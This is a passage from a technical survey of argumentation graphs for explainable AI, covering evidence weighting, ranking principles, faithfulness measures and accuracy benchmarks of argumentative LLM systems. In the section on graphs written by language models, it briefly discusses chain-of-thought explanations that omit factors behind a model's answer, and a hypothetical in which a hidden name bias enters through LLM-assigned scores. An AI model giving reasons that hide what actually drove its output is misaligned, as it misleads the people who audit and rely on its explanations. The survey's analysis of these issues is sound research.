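Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.43. The combined evidence triples the odds of pneumonia, but the patient still probably doesn't have it, because most patients with a cough don't. A doctor who saw only the two weights could easily conclude that the patient probably does. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore display the prior separately, but seven of the ten machine learning practitioners in their user study struggled with prior probabilities during the tutorial.

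Simple addition also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. If a second doctor listens to the same lungs and hears the same crackles, counting this as new evidence multiplies the odds by 6 again and raises the probability to 0.82, even though the second exam adds little information. The exact formula avoids this by calculating each weight given the evidence already counted. That is often impractical, so Le and colleagues use a naive Bayes model, which assumes this independence.

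They also let an expert multiply each weight by a number for its importance. If the model treats dense hair around a lesion as strong evidence, for example, a clinician could set this number to zero because the hair has no medical relevance.

### Evaluative AI as a ranking problem

In 2026, Miller joined Xiang Yin, Nico Potyka, Antonio Rago and Francesca Toni in proposing argument graphs as a better foundation for evaluative AI. Yin and colleagues start with hypotheses and pieces of evidence, each with a base score. Evidence can count for or against a hypothesis or another piece of evidence, and one hypothesis can count for or against another. Each relation has a weight between 0 and 1. The problem is to rank the hypotheses by plausibility, with ties allowed.

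This information translates directly into an edge-weighted QBAF, the kind of graph Potyka used for neural networks. Hypotheses and evidence become arguments, and the relations become supports and attacks. The calculation multiplies the strength of each attacker or supporter by the weight of its link and then applies a gradual semantics as usual. The final strengths of the hypotheses determine their ranking.

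The example in the proposal has three layers. Symptoms and test results, such as a high fever, a cough and a positive PCR test, are at the bottom. They bear on the diagnoses in the middle, which include viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia and asthma, and the diagnoses bear on the treatments at the top. A diagnosis is therefore a hypothesis about the symptoms and also evidence about the treatments. With every base score at 0.5 and every link weight at 1, a rule called O-QuAD gives these strengths:

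| Treatment | Strength |
|---|---|
| Anti-viral drugs | 0.40 |
| Antibiotics | 0.40 |
| Bronchodilator | 0.31 |

All three treatments end with scores below their base scores, so the reasons against each one outweigh the reasons for it. A ranking alone would not show this, because one option always comes first, even when all of them are poor.

Yin and colleagues list principles that a good ranking should satisfy. Four of them concern how evidence affects a hypothesis's position:

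- Monotonicity: new or stronger evidence for a hypothesis never lowers its rank.
- Balance: if the evidence for and against a hypothesis cancels out, changes that keep the two sides equal do not affect the ranking.
- Equivalence: hypotheses with the same evidence for and against them, and the same initial weights, rank equally.
- Dominance: if the evidence against two hypotheses is equivalent, the one with more or stronger evidence for it ranks at least as high.

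They state that several existing rules, including O-QuAD and an edge-weighted version of quadratic energy, satisfy all four. For monotonicity they rely on a proof in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025). That proof is about strengths, and ranks can behave differently when two hypotheses share evidence. Suppose diagnosis A starts at 0.5 and diagnosis B at 0.4, and a symptom supports A with a weight of 0.2 and B with a weight of 0.8. While the symptom's score is 0, A ranks first. If the doctor confirms the symptom and raises its score to 1, quadratic energy gives A 0.519 and B 0.634. A drops to second place even though the evidence for it has become stronger. This is the right result, because the symptom points mainly to B, so the principle needs an exception for shared evidence.

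Balance applies only when the two sides were equal to begin with, so adding a supporter and an attacker of equal strength can still change a hypothesis's score. Under DF-QuAD, a hypothesis with a base score of 0.5 and one supporter of 0.8 ends at 0.9. Adding a supporter and an attacker of 0.5 each lowers it to 0.7, which could move it out of first place. With weight of evidence, two equal and opposite pieces of evidence would cancel out.

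A fifth principle, robustness, requires that small changes in the evidence or its weights do not cause large or counterintuitive changes in the ranking. Yin and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing rules guarantee this, and that new ones may be needed. Some instability is unavoidable near a tie. In the medical example, the slightest change that favours antibiotics over anti-viral drugs would put antibiotics first, and a doctor who saw only the order could mistake that order for a clear preference. The two remaining principles require that users can understand the ranking and challenge it.

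### What the graph adds and what it loses

A list of weights, such as a feature attribution, is poor at showing how one piece of evidence undermines another. Suppose the pneumonia patient has an old lung scar that would cause crackles anyway, and that such scars are equally common with and without pneumonia. The crackles are then no longer evidence of pneumonia, and its probability should fall from 0.43 to 0.11. A naive Bayes model gives the scar a weight of 0 and leaves the probability at 0.43.

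The exact formula gives the right total, but if the crackles come first in the calculation, it gives the scar a weight of −1.79. A reader would take the scar for strong evidence against pneumonia, when it only cancels the evidence from the crackles. In an argument graph, the scar attacks the argument about the crackles, so the doctor can see this relationship.

Another advantage is that the layers show intermediate steps, such as the diagnosis, which a list of weights like SHAP's leaves out. A doctor who has ruled out bacterial pneumonia can challenge that diagnosis in the graph, and the strengths of the treatments will change. Yin and colleagues also suggest that specialists, or separate AI agents, could each contribute the part of the graph that matches their expertise. They acknowledge that users could add misleading evidence, and their proposal assumes that someone has already built the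 graph correctly.

The drawback is that the numbers can no longer be read as probabilities. If weight of evidence gives a probability of 0.43 for pneumonia, about 43 of every 100 such patients should have it, and a hospital can check this against its records. A strength of 0.40 for antibiotics implies no such frequency. The strengths of mutually exclusive diagnoses also need not add up to 1. The inputs are harder to justify too. One can estimate likelihood ratios from data, but *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) found no standard method for deriving an argument's base score from its structure. *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (2022) proposes a probabilistic interpretation, but only for one class of gradual semantics.

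The loss can be avoided in simple cases. Potyka's rule for neural networks adds weighted strengths to the log-odds of a base score, the same sum as in the pneumonia table. The claim's strength is 0.43 if its base score is 0.2, the crackles support it with a weight of 1.79 and the normal temperature attacks it with a weight of 0.69. But Yin and colleagues limit link weights to 1, so under this rule a single piece of evidence can have a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.7. Dividing all the logarithms by the same number would bring them within this limit and preserve the ranking, but the strengths would no longer be probabilities. The strengths also stop matching probabilities when an argument such as the scar lowers the strength of the crackles, because probability theory does not reduce the weight of doubtful evidence in proportion to the doubt.

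### Whether a ranking is a recommendation

A ranked list of hypotheses seems to bring back the recommendations that Miller wanted to remove. In 2023, Miller described ranked lists as one form of recommendation and warned that showing a probability for each option might make people fixate on the most likely one. Yin and colleagues reply that the ranking reflects the system's "preferences" given the evidence and is not a final decision, because the person still has to compare the hypotheses and can challenge any part of the graph. They add that a ranking shows several hypotheses, whereas a recommendation offers only one.

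The objection was about how people react to the list, and this reply only explains how designers intend them to use it. Bluster could also describe every piece of advice as a mere preference. The proposal includes no experiment testing whether doctors treat the first item as the answer.

Hiding the ranking would not entirely remove the problem, because the evidence can point to an answer just as clearly. When all hypotheses start out equally likely, the model predicts the one with the largest total weight of evidence, and a reader can often find it at a glance. In the study by Le and colleagues, all the evidence about one house favoured a medium price, and every participant who explained their choice chose medium, although the correct answer was high.

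A tool could still use the ranking without displaying it. Miller suggests highlighting every option within a set margin of the most likely one, and perhaps hiding the probabilities. In the medical example, a margin of 0.05 would mean presenting anti-viral drugs and antibiotics in no particular order, while still letting users examine the bronchodilator if they wanted to.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) shows how little separates tools that give a verdict from tools that give only the evidence. Its system uses clinical guidelines to build a separate argument graph for each of nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Many of the arguments are conditional. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores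 below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For each patient, the system removes the arguments that do not apply and uses DF-QuAD to calculate a strength for every treatment. The paper describes this support for open-ended decisions as in the spirit of evaluative AI, yet the system recommends treatments. The same graphs would work without the recommendations if doctors could open the graph for whichever treatment they had in mind.

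## Does the graph describe what the model did?

An argument graph explains a model's output only if its reasons are the ones that produced that output. This depends on three separate things: whether the graph leads to the same outputs as the model, whether its arguments and links follow the steps the model took, and whether readers take labels such as "support" and "base score" to mean what they mean inside the model.

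Two models can produce the same outputs through different steps. The version of the pizzeria model that first counts the faults on the menu gives the same answers as the original, but its graph is different. Researchers disagree about whether explanations should reflect such differences. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that two neural networks with identical outputs should always get identical feature attributions. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* finds this requirement partly questionable, because internal differences can help a developer debug a model. A loan applicant who only wants to know what would change the decision could do without this information.

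### Measuring the match

Most measures of faithfulness concern outputs. Some count how often the explanation and the model give the same label. Others record how far the model's confidence falls when the explanation's highest-ranked words or features are deleted. Chan and colleagues (2022) compared six measures for text classifiers and found that the most faithful method on one could be the least faithful on another.

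*SpArX*, the method that merges similar neurons before translating a network into a graph, starts from the observation that an explanation can match a network's outputs without matching its mechanics. It therefore uses two measures, both of which compare the merged network with the original on a set of examples:

Input-output unfaithfulness = the sum, over all examples and outputs, of (original output − merged output)²

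Structural unfaithfulness = the sum, over all examples and hidden neurons, of (neuron's activation − activation of the merged neuron that replaces it)²

A perfect match scores 0. When the graph explains a single output, both sums give more weight to examples that resemble the input.

Input-output unfaithfulness and structural unfaithfulness can differ widely for the same graph. Suppose two neurons have activations of 0.9 and 0.1 and equal outgoing weights. One merged neuron with an activation of 0.5 and twice the weight has exactly the same effect on the output, so input-output unfaithfulness is 0. Structural unfaithfulness is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, because the graph shows one reason of medium strength in place of a strong one and a very weak one.

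Potyka's exact translation scores 0 on both measures, because every argument has the same strength as its neuron. Unfaithfulness appears only when SpArX merges neurons, and it grows as the graph gets smaller. Ayoobi and colleagues compared SpArX with LIME and with HAP, which compresses networks by pruning them. According to Rago's summary, SpArX was more faithful than the baselines.

Kim and Lee used the same measures to compare the original method with their own, which merges one layer at a time. They trained networks with 5, 10 or 20 hidden layers on 569 breast tumour samples, and their method did better on both measures at every size. With 20 layers of 100 neurons, it reduced input-output unfaithfulness by 21%, from 0.0131 to 0.0104 (Kim and Lee give 26%), but structural unfaithfulness by only 6%, from 0.4342 to 0.4084. Structural unfaithfulness jumped at certain layers, because a merged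 layer passes slightly wrong activations to the next layer, which can amplify the error.

Neither measure has a threshold below which a graph counts as faithful. An output that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 adds 0.0004 to the total but changes the label, while one that moves from 0.99 to 0.70 adds 0.084 and does not change it. Anyone who relies on the label would also want to know how often the merged network gives a different label.

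For random forests, Potyka and colleagues can prove that their graph describes what the model did, while others have to measure this with a score. Once someone specifies the feature values, the graph accepts exactly one rule from each tree, the one that the tree applies to those values. The graph therefore matches the forest's steps as well as its votes, apart from ties and the complication with more than two classes. Estimating the reasons from random samples, several hundred in the iris experiment, adds little error. If 500 samples that fit a reason all lead to the same class, one can be 95% confident that the true share leading to that class is above 99%.

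The debates that Kori and colleagues generate about images raise an additional problem, because they explain a stand-in for the original classifier. Checking that both classifiers give the same label would not show that they rely on the same features. One could recognise a cat by its ears and the other by the sofa it is lying on.

### What a smaller graph loses

Peacock and colleagues studied how merging affects the reasons themselves. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers on four datasets and scored every argument and link for its influence on the output, before and after merging. An argument's score measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the argument's base score. A link's score is its average effect across many combinations of the other links. To compare the two graphs, they averaged the original scores of the neurons or links that SpArX had merged.

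The table gives the percentage of the ten most influential arguments and links that stayed in the top ten after light (20%) and heavy (80%) compression.

| Dataset | Arguments, 20% | Arguments, 80% | Links, 20% | Links, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 58 | 73 | 28 | 39 |
| Diabetes | 82 | 59 | 25 | 49 |
| Breast cancer | 78 | 60 | 27 | 28 |
| COMPAS | 88 | 60 | 31 | 62 |

Compression keeps most of the important arguments but loses most of the important links, even when it is light. At 20% compression, the most influential link stayed in the top ten in only 24% to 41% of cases. The figures for links improve under heavy compression, probably because fewer links remain, so ten of them make up more of the graph.

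This result is especially awkward for argument graphs, because the links are the main thing they add to a list of SHAP values.

The networks in that test, however, had at most ten neurons per hidden layer, because link scores take so long to compute. Both kinds of score also ignore the weights on the links, and without those weights the graph no longer performs the same calculation as the network. The scores therefore measure influence in a simplified graph, and influence in the network itself could be preserved better or worse.

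In another experiment, Peacock and colleagues calculated how to change the weights in a merged graph so that its output would reach a chosen value, then transferred the new weights to the original network. They split each weight equally among the links that SpArX had merged. The original network reached the target in only 2% to 21% of cases, depending on the dataset and the amount of compression, although its output moved closer in about 80% or more. They suspect that the equal split was the main cause of the misses. Even so, someone who found a correction on the merged graph could not assume that it would work in the original network.

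### Whether each reason makes a difference

One can also check each reason in an explanation separately. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* shows why this matters with the example of a patient who is told that their predicted risk of disease is high partly because of a high blood test value. The patient changes their lifestyle to lower the value, but the prediction would have been the same with a low one. If the patient finds this out, they lose trust in a system whose diagnosis may have been correct; otherwise, they continue to rely on a misleading explanation.

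The paper defines three forms of descriptive accuracy, which is its term for a match between an explanation and the model's internal workings:

- Naive: for every reason in the explanation, at least one change to that reason alone alters the probability of the output.
- Structural: every link in the explanation is also a direct connection in the model.
- Dialectical: any change to a supporting reason lowers the probability of the output, and any change to an attacking reason raises it.

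In the paper's example, a classifier predicts problematic external events from a company's share price trend, a currency devaluation, a healthy housing market and a negative news cycle. When all four are present, the predicted probability is 1. It would still be 1 without the devaluation, but SHAP gives the devaluation a value of +0.03, which a reader would take to mean that it is a weak reason for the prediction. The value is above zero because SHAP averages over cases where the other features are unknown, and in some of those the devaluation matters.

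Tests on several Bayesian classifiers and on chains of tree-based classifiers found such mismatches. LIME, unlike SHAP, often included features that made no difference. Both methods systematically broke the structural condition because they connect inputs directly to outputs, and both often broke the dialectical condition, even in versions adapted to follow the model's structure. The paper's own method keeps a link only if it passes the structural and dialectical tests, so it satisfies all three conditions by definition.

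These conditions penalise false reasons but not missing ones, so an explanation with no reasons would satisfy all of them. For the pizzeria menu with both a misspelling and pineapple, SHAP gives each fault a value of −0.125. This explanation fails the naive test because correcting either fault alone changes nothing. The graph with no links passes, but the restaurant's owner can't learn from it what is wrong with the menu.

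*On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI* notes that one argument per feature is often not enough to capture effects that change direction or depend on other features, and recommends refining the graph for the application. For the pizzeria, one could add an argument for the combination of misspelling and pineapple, which would attack *Italian* because removing both faults raises it from 0 to 1. But adding arguments for combinations makes the graph larger. A model with 30 features has 435 possible pairs, and a graph with an argument for each would be as hard to read as the networks SpArX is meant to shrink.

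### What the labels mean

Even an exact graph can mislead if its vocabulary suggests something the model does not contain. People normally understand a base score as the strength of a reason before the arguments around it are considered. Kim and Lee point out that a neural network has no such prior strength, because its parameters start as random numbers. Training then sets the biases and weights together. A neuron's base score is its activation when all its inputs are zero.

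The meaning of a zero input depends on how the programmer coded the data. Suppose x₁ in the small network with two hidden neurons records whether a loan applicant has a job, and supports h₁, which has a base score of 0.5, with a weight of 2. The programmer could equally have recorded whether the applicant is unemployed. To give the same outputs, the network would then need a weight of −2 and a bias of 2, which corresponds to a base score of 0.881. For an employed applicant, the first graph shows having a job as a full-strength reason in favour of h₁. The second shows unemployment as an attack with a strength of 0 on an argument that already had a high base score. Both graphs are exact, and the network's calculation is the same in each, but only the first would lead the applicant to conclude that the job helped.

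The labels "attack" and "support" are easier to defend when they follow the dialectical condition, because a reader can then predict what changing a reason would do. The paper on descriptive accuracy tested this condition in a user study and found that it mostly agreed with human judgement. For hidden neurons, it is hard to say even what the reason is, because nobody decided what each neuron should represent. SpArX merges neurons whose activations rise and fall together on the available examples, but such neurons can respond to different things.

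### Graphs written by language models

When a language model writes the arguments and a fixed rule computes the decision, researchers often claim faithfulness without measuring it. Dejl and colleagues call explanations drawn from such graphs "faithful by construction". Freedman and colleagues repeat the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's claim that interpretable models provide explanations "faithful to what the model actually computes".

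Whether this is right depends on what "the model" means. If it means the whole system, the claim holds for the last step, because anyone with the graph and the rule can recompute the verdict. But Freedman and colleagues start from a different complaint, that language models cannot explain their outputs in a way that reflects their "reasoning" and knowledge. The graph does not fix this, because it does not show whether its arguments and scores are why the model would have given a particular answer by itself.

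In their example about Kepler, a direct prompt produced the answer that Spain had never banned his works, while the argumentative system labelled the claim that it had banned them true. The system's graph cannot explain the direct answer, because it explains a new decision that the system reached by a different process.

A hidden influence can also enter through the base scores. Suppose a claim that an applicant will repay starts at 0.5, and missed payments attack it with a score of 0.6. The language model scores nine years in the same job at 0.8, so DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.6, which counts as true. For a second applicant with the same record but a foreign-sounding name, the model scores the same argument at 0.5. The claim then ends at 0.45 and counts as false. Each graph accurately shows how its verdict follows from its scores, but the name appears in neither. An auditor could discover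 the influence by changing only the name and running the system again, and the graph would then show which score had changed.

Research on written reasoning suggests that the graph may not describe what the model did. Dejl and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's chain of thought can leave out factors that affected its answer.

Advocates of argument graphs use such findings to criticise chain-of-thought explanations. The criticism is partly justified, because a fixed rule at least guarantees that the graph's verdict follows from the stated reasons. But similar models write the arguments and choose the scores, so a factor the graph omits can still influence both. The tests by Freedman and colleagues do not address this, because they measure whether the verdicts are correct, and a model could reach a correct score for reasons unrelated to the accompanying argument.

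The treatment system by Dejl and colleagues narrows the gap between the graph and what the model did, because a language model writes and scores the arguments before the system receives a patient's notes. An irrelevant detail in the notes therefore cannot change an argument's score. It can still affect which facts the model extracts to decide which arguments apply, but a doctor can check those facts against the notes.

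### Whether the model's own reasons matter

Defenders can reply that the decision comes from the graph, not the language model, so the model's internal reasoning doesn't matter. Cakar and Kristensson (2026) make a broader version of this case in *The Argument is the Explanation*. They argue that humans are black boxes too, and that society manages by judging people on arguments others can verify. They think AI should meet the same standard, and that people need reasoning they can check more than access to a model's mechanism.

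Their own system applies this idea to risk assessment. A panel of language model agents writes a report, and a fine-tuned model extracts the claims from it. A classifier then labels the relation between each pair of claims as support, attack or neither. Users can supply a file of facts, and the system flags any claim that one of these facts attacks.

The reply is convincing when the question is whether a conclusion is justified, since a sound argument for refusing a loan remains sound whatever produced it. The reply is much weaker when the question is how the system will behave next time, or whether it treats similar people alike. The two applicants with different names could each receive a reasonable-looking argument even if the system treated them differently. When courts and employers judge people, they consider past conduct and how the person treated others in the same position, as well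 as stated reasons.

The reply also suits some systems better than others. An argumentative LLM computes its verdict from the graph. In the risk assessment system, the graph is built from a report that the agents have already written, so it is a post hoc account of that text and can misrepresent it. On a standard collection of short argumentative texts, the best relation classifier had an F1 score of 0.81, and the smaller one that Cakar and Kristensson use had 0.79. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Some links will therefore be wrong, and a reader who checks only the graph could reject a claim because of an objection that the agents never made.

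If the decision comes from the graph, it also depends on the rule that calculates the graph's strengths, and somebody chose that rule. DF-QuAD can label a claim true when quadratic energy labels it false, as in the earlier example with two middling objections, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the claim that an applicant will repay has a base score of 0.5. A steady job and some savings support it with scores of 0.5 each, and missed payments attack it with a score of 0.8.

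DF-QuAD combines the two supporters into 0.75, which is less than 0.8, so the claim ends at 0.475 and the label is false. Quadratic energy adds the supporters up to 1.0, which is more than 0.8, so the claim ends at about 0.519 and the label is true. Potyka's rule for neural networks, with weights of 1 and −1, also gives true, at about 0.55.

DF-QuAD and quadratic energy would still disagree if the scores changed slightly. With these two supporters, they give opposite labels whenever the attacker's score is strictly between 0.75 and 1. Each label follows exactly from the graph under the rule that produced it, so each explanation is faithful by construction. But both explanations contain the same three arguments and base scores, so an applicant who sees only those cannot tell why the answer was no.

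## What deciding through arguments does to accuracy

A verdict can follow exactly from its graph and still be wrong. Early tests suggested that using an argumentative system was about as accurate as asking the same model directly, but later comparisons have been less favorable to argumentation.

### The first test

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims. One set covers common misconceptions, another requires several steps of reasoning, and the third comes from medical exams. Half the claims in each set are true, so guessing would score 50%. The comparison methods were a direct question, a chain of thought, and a request for a confidence score from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 counting as "true". The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over the seven main models, which all date from 2024 or earlier.

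| Method | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72 | 66 | 60 |
| Confidence score | 72 | 65 | 59 |
| Chain of thought | 74 | 68 | 62 |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim, depth 1 | 67 | 60 | 55 |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim, depth 2 | 67 | 61 | 56 |
| ArgLLM, scored claim, depth 1 | 74 | 66 | 58 |
| ArgLLM, scored claim, depth 2 | 73 | 65 | 58 |

When the model also scored the claim, the ArgLLM was nearly as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting. When the claim started with a neutral score and the arguments went only one level deep, the ArgLLM was about six points less accurate than asking the model directly. Freedman and colleagues' conclusion that ArgLLMs add explanations without compromising accuracy is therefore true only of the version in which the model scores the claim.

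Even in that version, the arguments add little accuracy. The confidence score alone gives the right label 65.7% of the time across the three sets. The ArgLLM starts from nearly the same score, adds one supporting and one attacking argument, and reaches 66.0%. The Kepler example, in which the claim's own base score mostly determined the result, was apparently not unusual.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a larger model, GPT-4o, on the medical claims. It scored 85% both with a direct question and with a chain of thought. As an ArgLLM at depth 1, it scored 83% with a scored claim and 74% with a neutral one. With 500 claims, chance could easily explain the two-point gap but not the eleven-point one. The researchers suggest that, without special training, even powerful models may be limited at writing and scoring arguments.

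### Real debates and a newer model

In November 2026, Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 questions about how real debates ended. For example, the model read the transcript of a US Supreme Court case and judged whether the petitioner won, or read a Wikipedia discussion and judged whether the editors decided to delete the page. The model's direct answers were right 74.4% of the time. An ArgLLM with a neutral claim was right 65.7% of the time at depth 1 and 64.6% at depth 2.

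On the Wikipedia discussions, direct answers scored 97.4% and the ArgLLM at depth 1 scored 87.4%. One likely reason is that an ArgLLM prompts for one argument on each side, so a discussion in which nearly everyone agreed can look evenly divided.

Han and colleagues then designed a method specifically for debates. For each selected speaker, the model writes an argument from that speaker's point of view and marks it as a support or an attack. In a second layer, each speaker supports one first-layer argument and attacks one. A separate "decision model", which returns probabilities for preset answers instead of text, supplies the claim's base score. DF-QuAD, adapted for weighted links, computes the verdict.

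Their full method reached 78.4%. To find out why, they removed parts of it:

| Method, at depth 2 where it uses a graph | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, neutral claim | 64.6 |
| Speakers' arguments, neutral claim, one score per argument | 72.4 |
| The same, with separate scores for arguments and links | 74.8 |
| Speakers' arguments, scored claim, one score per argument | 76.7 |
| Full method: scored claim and separate scores | 78.4 |
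| DeepSeek reads the full graph and decides | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek answers directly | 74.4 |
| Decision model answers directly | 77.0 |

Accuracy rises most, by almost eight points, with the move from the ArgLLM to the speakers' arguments. The new graphs contain more arguments as well as better-grounded ones, so the use of the speakers' arguments may not explain the whole gain. Scoring an argument's truth and importance separately adds about two more points. An ArgLLM combines them in a single score, whereas here an argument with a base score of 0.9 for truth and a link weight of 0.2 for importance contributes only 0.18.

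With both changes and a neutral claim, the method slightly outperforms DeepSeek's direct answers. This is the best evidence that a system can decide from the arguments alone without losing accuracy.

The claim's base score adds the rest. Accuracy is 75.3% when DeepSeek supplies that score, three points lower than when the decision model does. But the decision model alone is right 77.0% of the time, so the whole graph with its score improves on it by only 1.4 points, or 31 questions.

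Those gains came mainly from questions on which the decision model was unsure. When it gave one answer a probability of at least 0.8, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The reported percentages imply that this group contains about 1,270 questions. On the other 900 or so, the graph gained a net 39 correct answers, an improvement of about four points. DF-QuAD's arithmetic helps explain this, because a claim that starts at 0.55 becomes false once the attacking side leads by more than 0.09, while one that starts at 0.9 becomes false only if that lead exceeds 0.44.

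In one debate on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the decision model gave only a 38.5% chance that the side in favour had won more support from the audience. Two second-layer arguments gave reasons to doubt that the other side's emotional anecdotes would convert undecided voters. These arguments raised the claim's final strength from 0.49 to 0.53, which narrowly changed the verdict to the correct answer.

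The formal calculation also outperformed a language model that was given the same graph, including all its scores. When DeepSeek made the final decision from the graph, it was right 75.1% of the time, less often than the decision model whose estimate was already in the graph. A fixed rule at least gives that estimate a predictable weight, whereas a language model's decision may not reflect it at all.

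### Weighing retrieved evidence

Han and colleagues also tested ArgRAG on three fact-checking sets. It did worse than plain retrieval, in which the model simply reads the passages and answers. These are the percentages of correct answers with five passages per claim:

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without passages | 78.6 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| Plain retrieval with DeepSeek | 76.9 | 76.5 | 84.4 |
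| Plain retrieval with a decision model | 75.9 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
| ArgRAG | 68.7 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Han and colleagues' method, every claim | 79.1 | 75.9 | 81.0 |
| Han and colleagues' method, with a filter | 77.1 | 78.0 | 87.5 |

ArgRAG had done much better in its own paper's tests. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini ten passages for each claim about public health and reported accuracy of 89.8% for ArgRAG, 67.0% for plain retrieval and 83.8% for the model alone. On political claims with evidence from Reddit, ArgRAG scored 80.4%, plain retrieval 71.6% and the model alone 72.5%.

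In that test, the model's plain answers were less accurate when it read the passages, so much of ArgRAG's lead came from protecting the model against misleading evidence. Such evidence seems to be less of a problem for DeepSeek. On AVeriTeC, the passages raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, but using ArgRAG lowered it to below what it was without them. The two studies used different claims as well as different models, so the newer model may not explain the whole reversal.

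Han and colleagues' own fact-checking method builds an abstract framework of the passages and computes its grounded extension. DeepSeek then decides the answer from all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of the accepted ones. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the body of the same report and a correction in another publication attributed the hole to violent vomiting. With plain retrieval, the model answered yes. The method rated the body as more credible than the headline (0.62 against 0.40), so the headline was not accepted, and the model correctly answered no.

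With the filter, the method uses the graph only when the grounded extension rejects at least one passage, and otherwise uses plain retrieval. On DeepFact-Bench with ten passages, the extension accepted every passage for 93.5% of the claims. The filtered method's results on that set, probably including its best score of 87.5%, are therefore mostly those of plain retrieval. The decision model, which read the same passages without a graph, scored 86.5%. The percentages suggest that the set has only about 200 claims, so the filtered method's lead is two claims.

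On CONFACT with ten passages, the list of accepted passages improved accuracy only when combined with the credibility scores. The model scored 78.2% with neither, 76.7% with the list alone, 78.5% with the credibility scores alone and 80.3% with both. The method also lacks the main advantage of a built-in explanation, because a language model makes the final decision and need not follow the graph.

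### Estimating base scores

If most of the accuracy depends on scores, better ways of estimating them might help. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares the ArgLLM's method, which asks the model for a score directly, with three more elaborate ones. Each of the three has the model generate ten versions of a text and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Semantic entropy groups the versions by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Eccentricity and LUQ use a second model to judge how much the versions agree.

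Asking directly was the best method in 25 of the 36 tested combinations of model, claim set and ArgLLM version, including one tie, and it was never significantly worse than the best method. In one case, it scored 65.6% and the next best method scored 52.6%. With a neutral claim, eccentricity never scored above 55%.

Zhou and colleagues think the sampling methods struggle because arguments are long and contentious. A simpler problem may also be that these methods count variety as doubt, even when a model's outputs vary only because it can generate ten different good arguments for a claim. However, the models were small, each test ran only once, and converting the raw results into scores between 0 and 1 may have put the alternatives at a disadvantage.

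The website by Dejl and colleagues still gets scores by prompting the model for them directly. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) proposes combining the score the model outputs with the probabilities it assigns internally to the argument's text. It also derives the strength of each link from the probabilities the model assigns to "attack", "support" and "unrelated".

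Zhu and colleagues got better results by giving every retrieved passage a starting score of 0.5 than by reusing the search engine's relevance scores. A passage can match a claim's wording closely and still be unreliable. Han and colleagues had a model score the passages, which improved ArgRAG in all six of their settings, by as much as 4.5 points, though ArgRAG still trailed plain retrieval. In the debates, using different models for different scores worked best. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.5% when the decision model scored the arguments and links as well as the claim.

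The choice of gradual semantics matters much less for accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found only minor differences between DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and a third rule. Switching rules can reverse individual verdicts, as in the loan examples, but it apparently corrects about as many verdicts as it makes wrong.

### More models, more layers

Ng and colleagues tested MArgE, which merges the arguments of three small models, on the same kinds of claims as the first ArgLLMs. When GPT-4o mini scored only the arguments, the one-layer version judged 71.5% of the misconception claims correctly, compared with 71.0% for the best small model on its own. Having GPT-4o mini also score the claim itself raised accuracy by about 13 points on average across the three sets of claims, far more than any other design choice.

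Most of that gain comes from a stronger model's judgment. GPT-4o mini alone scored 80.2% on misconceptions, 79.4% on claims that need several reasoning steps and 76.0% on medical claims. The two-layer version of MArgE with a scored claim reached 83.7%, 80.4% and 73.3%. Merging the arguments therefore raised accuracy on the first two sets and lowered it on the medical one, where the small models are probably weakest.

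The accuracy of ART, which has arguments compete in pairs, also depends on the judge. Wadhwa and colleagues found that ART beat an ArgLLM in most settings and did best when a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged arguments written by smaller ones. When the large model also wrote the arguments, ART was less accurate than simpler methods. It scored 69.0% on the medical claims, compared with 76.0% for asking the model directly, and it trailed chain of thought by about seven points on claims that need several steps and four on misconceptions. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that extra branches of argument add noise when a strong model can already work out the answer step by step.

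A second layer of arguments has rarely improved accuracy. It added 0.1 points to Han and colleagues' debate method. In MArgE, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with a neutral claim and raised it by 0.9 with a scored one. In ART, with Llama 3.3 70B and one argument on each side, it lowered accuracy by between 13 and 18 points. Gorur and colleagues also saw accuracy fall in many of their two-layer forecasting graphs, which they attribute to irrelevant arguments in the second layer. A model that must rebut every argument will sometimes produce a bad rebuttal, which is still included in the calculation.

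In forecasting, unlike the other tasks, ArgLLMs were less accurate when the claim was scored than when it was left neutral. Averaged over six models at depth 1 without news articles, scoring the claim lowered accuracy from 73% to 70% on questions from Good Judgment Open and from 72% to 70% on questions from Metaculus, both forecasting sites. The models' training data ended before the events, so their scores for the claim could add little knowledge.

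News articles helped on Metaculus, in one case raising accuracy from 68% to 81%, but had mixed effects on the other site. Combining agents often worked better than using the weaker agents alone, but not always better than using the best one. Gorur and colleagues compare their results with those of ordinary ArgLLMs rather than with direct answers, so their results don't show whether arguing improves a forecast.

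### Whether the loss is worth accepting

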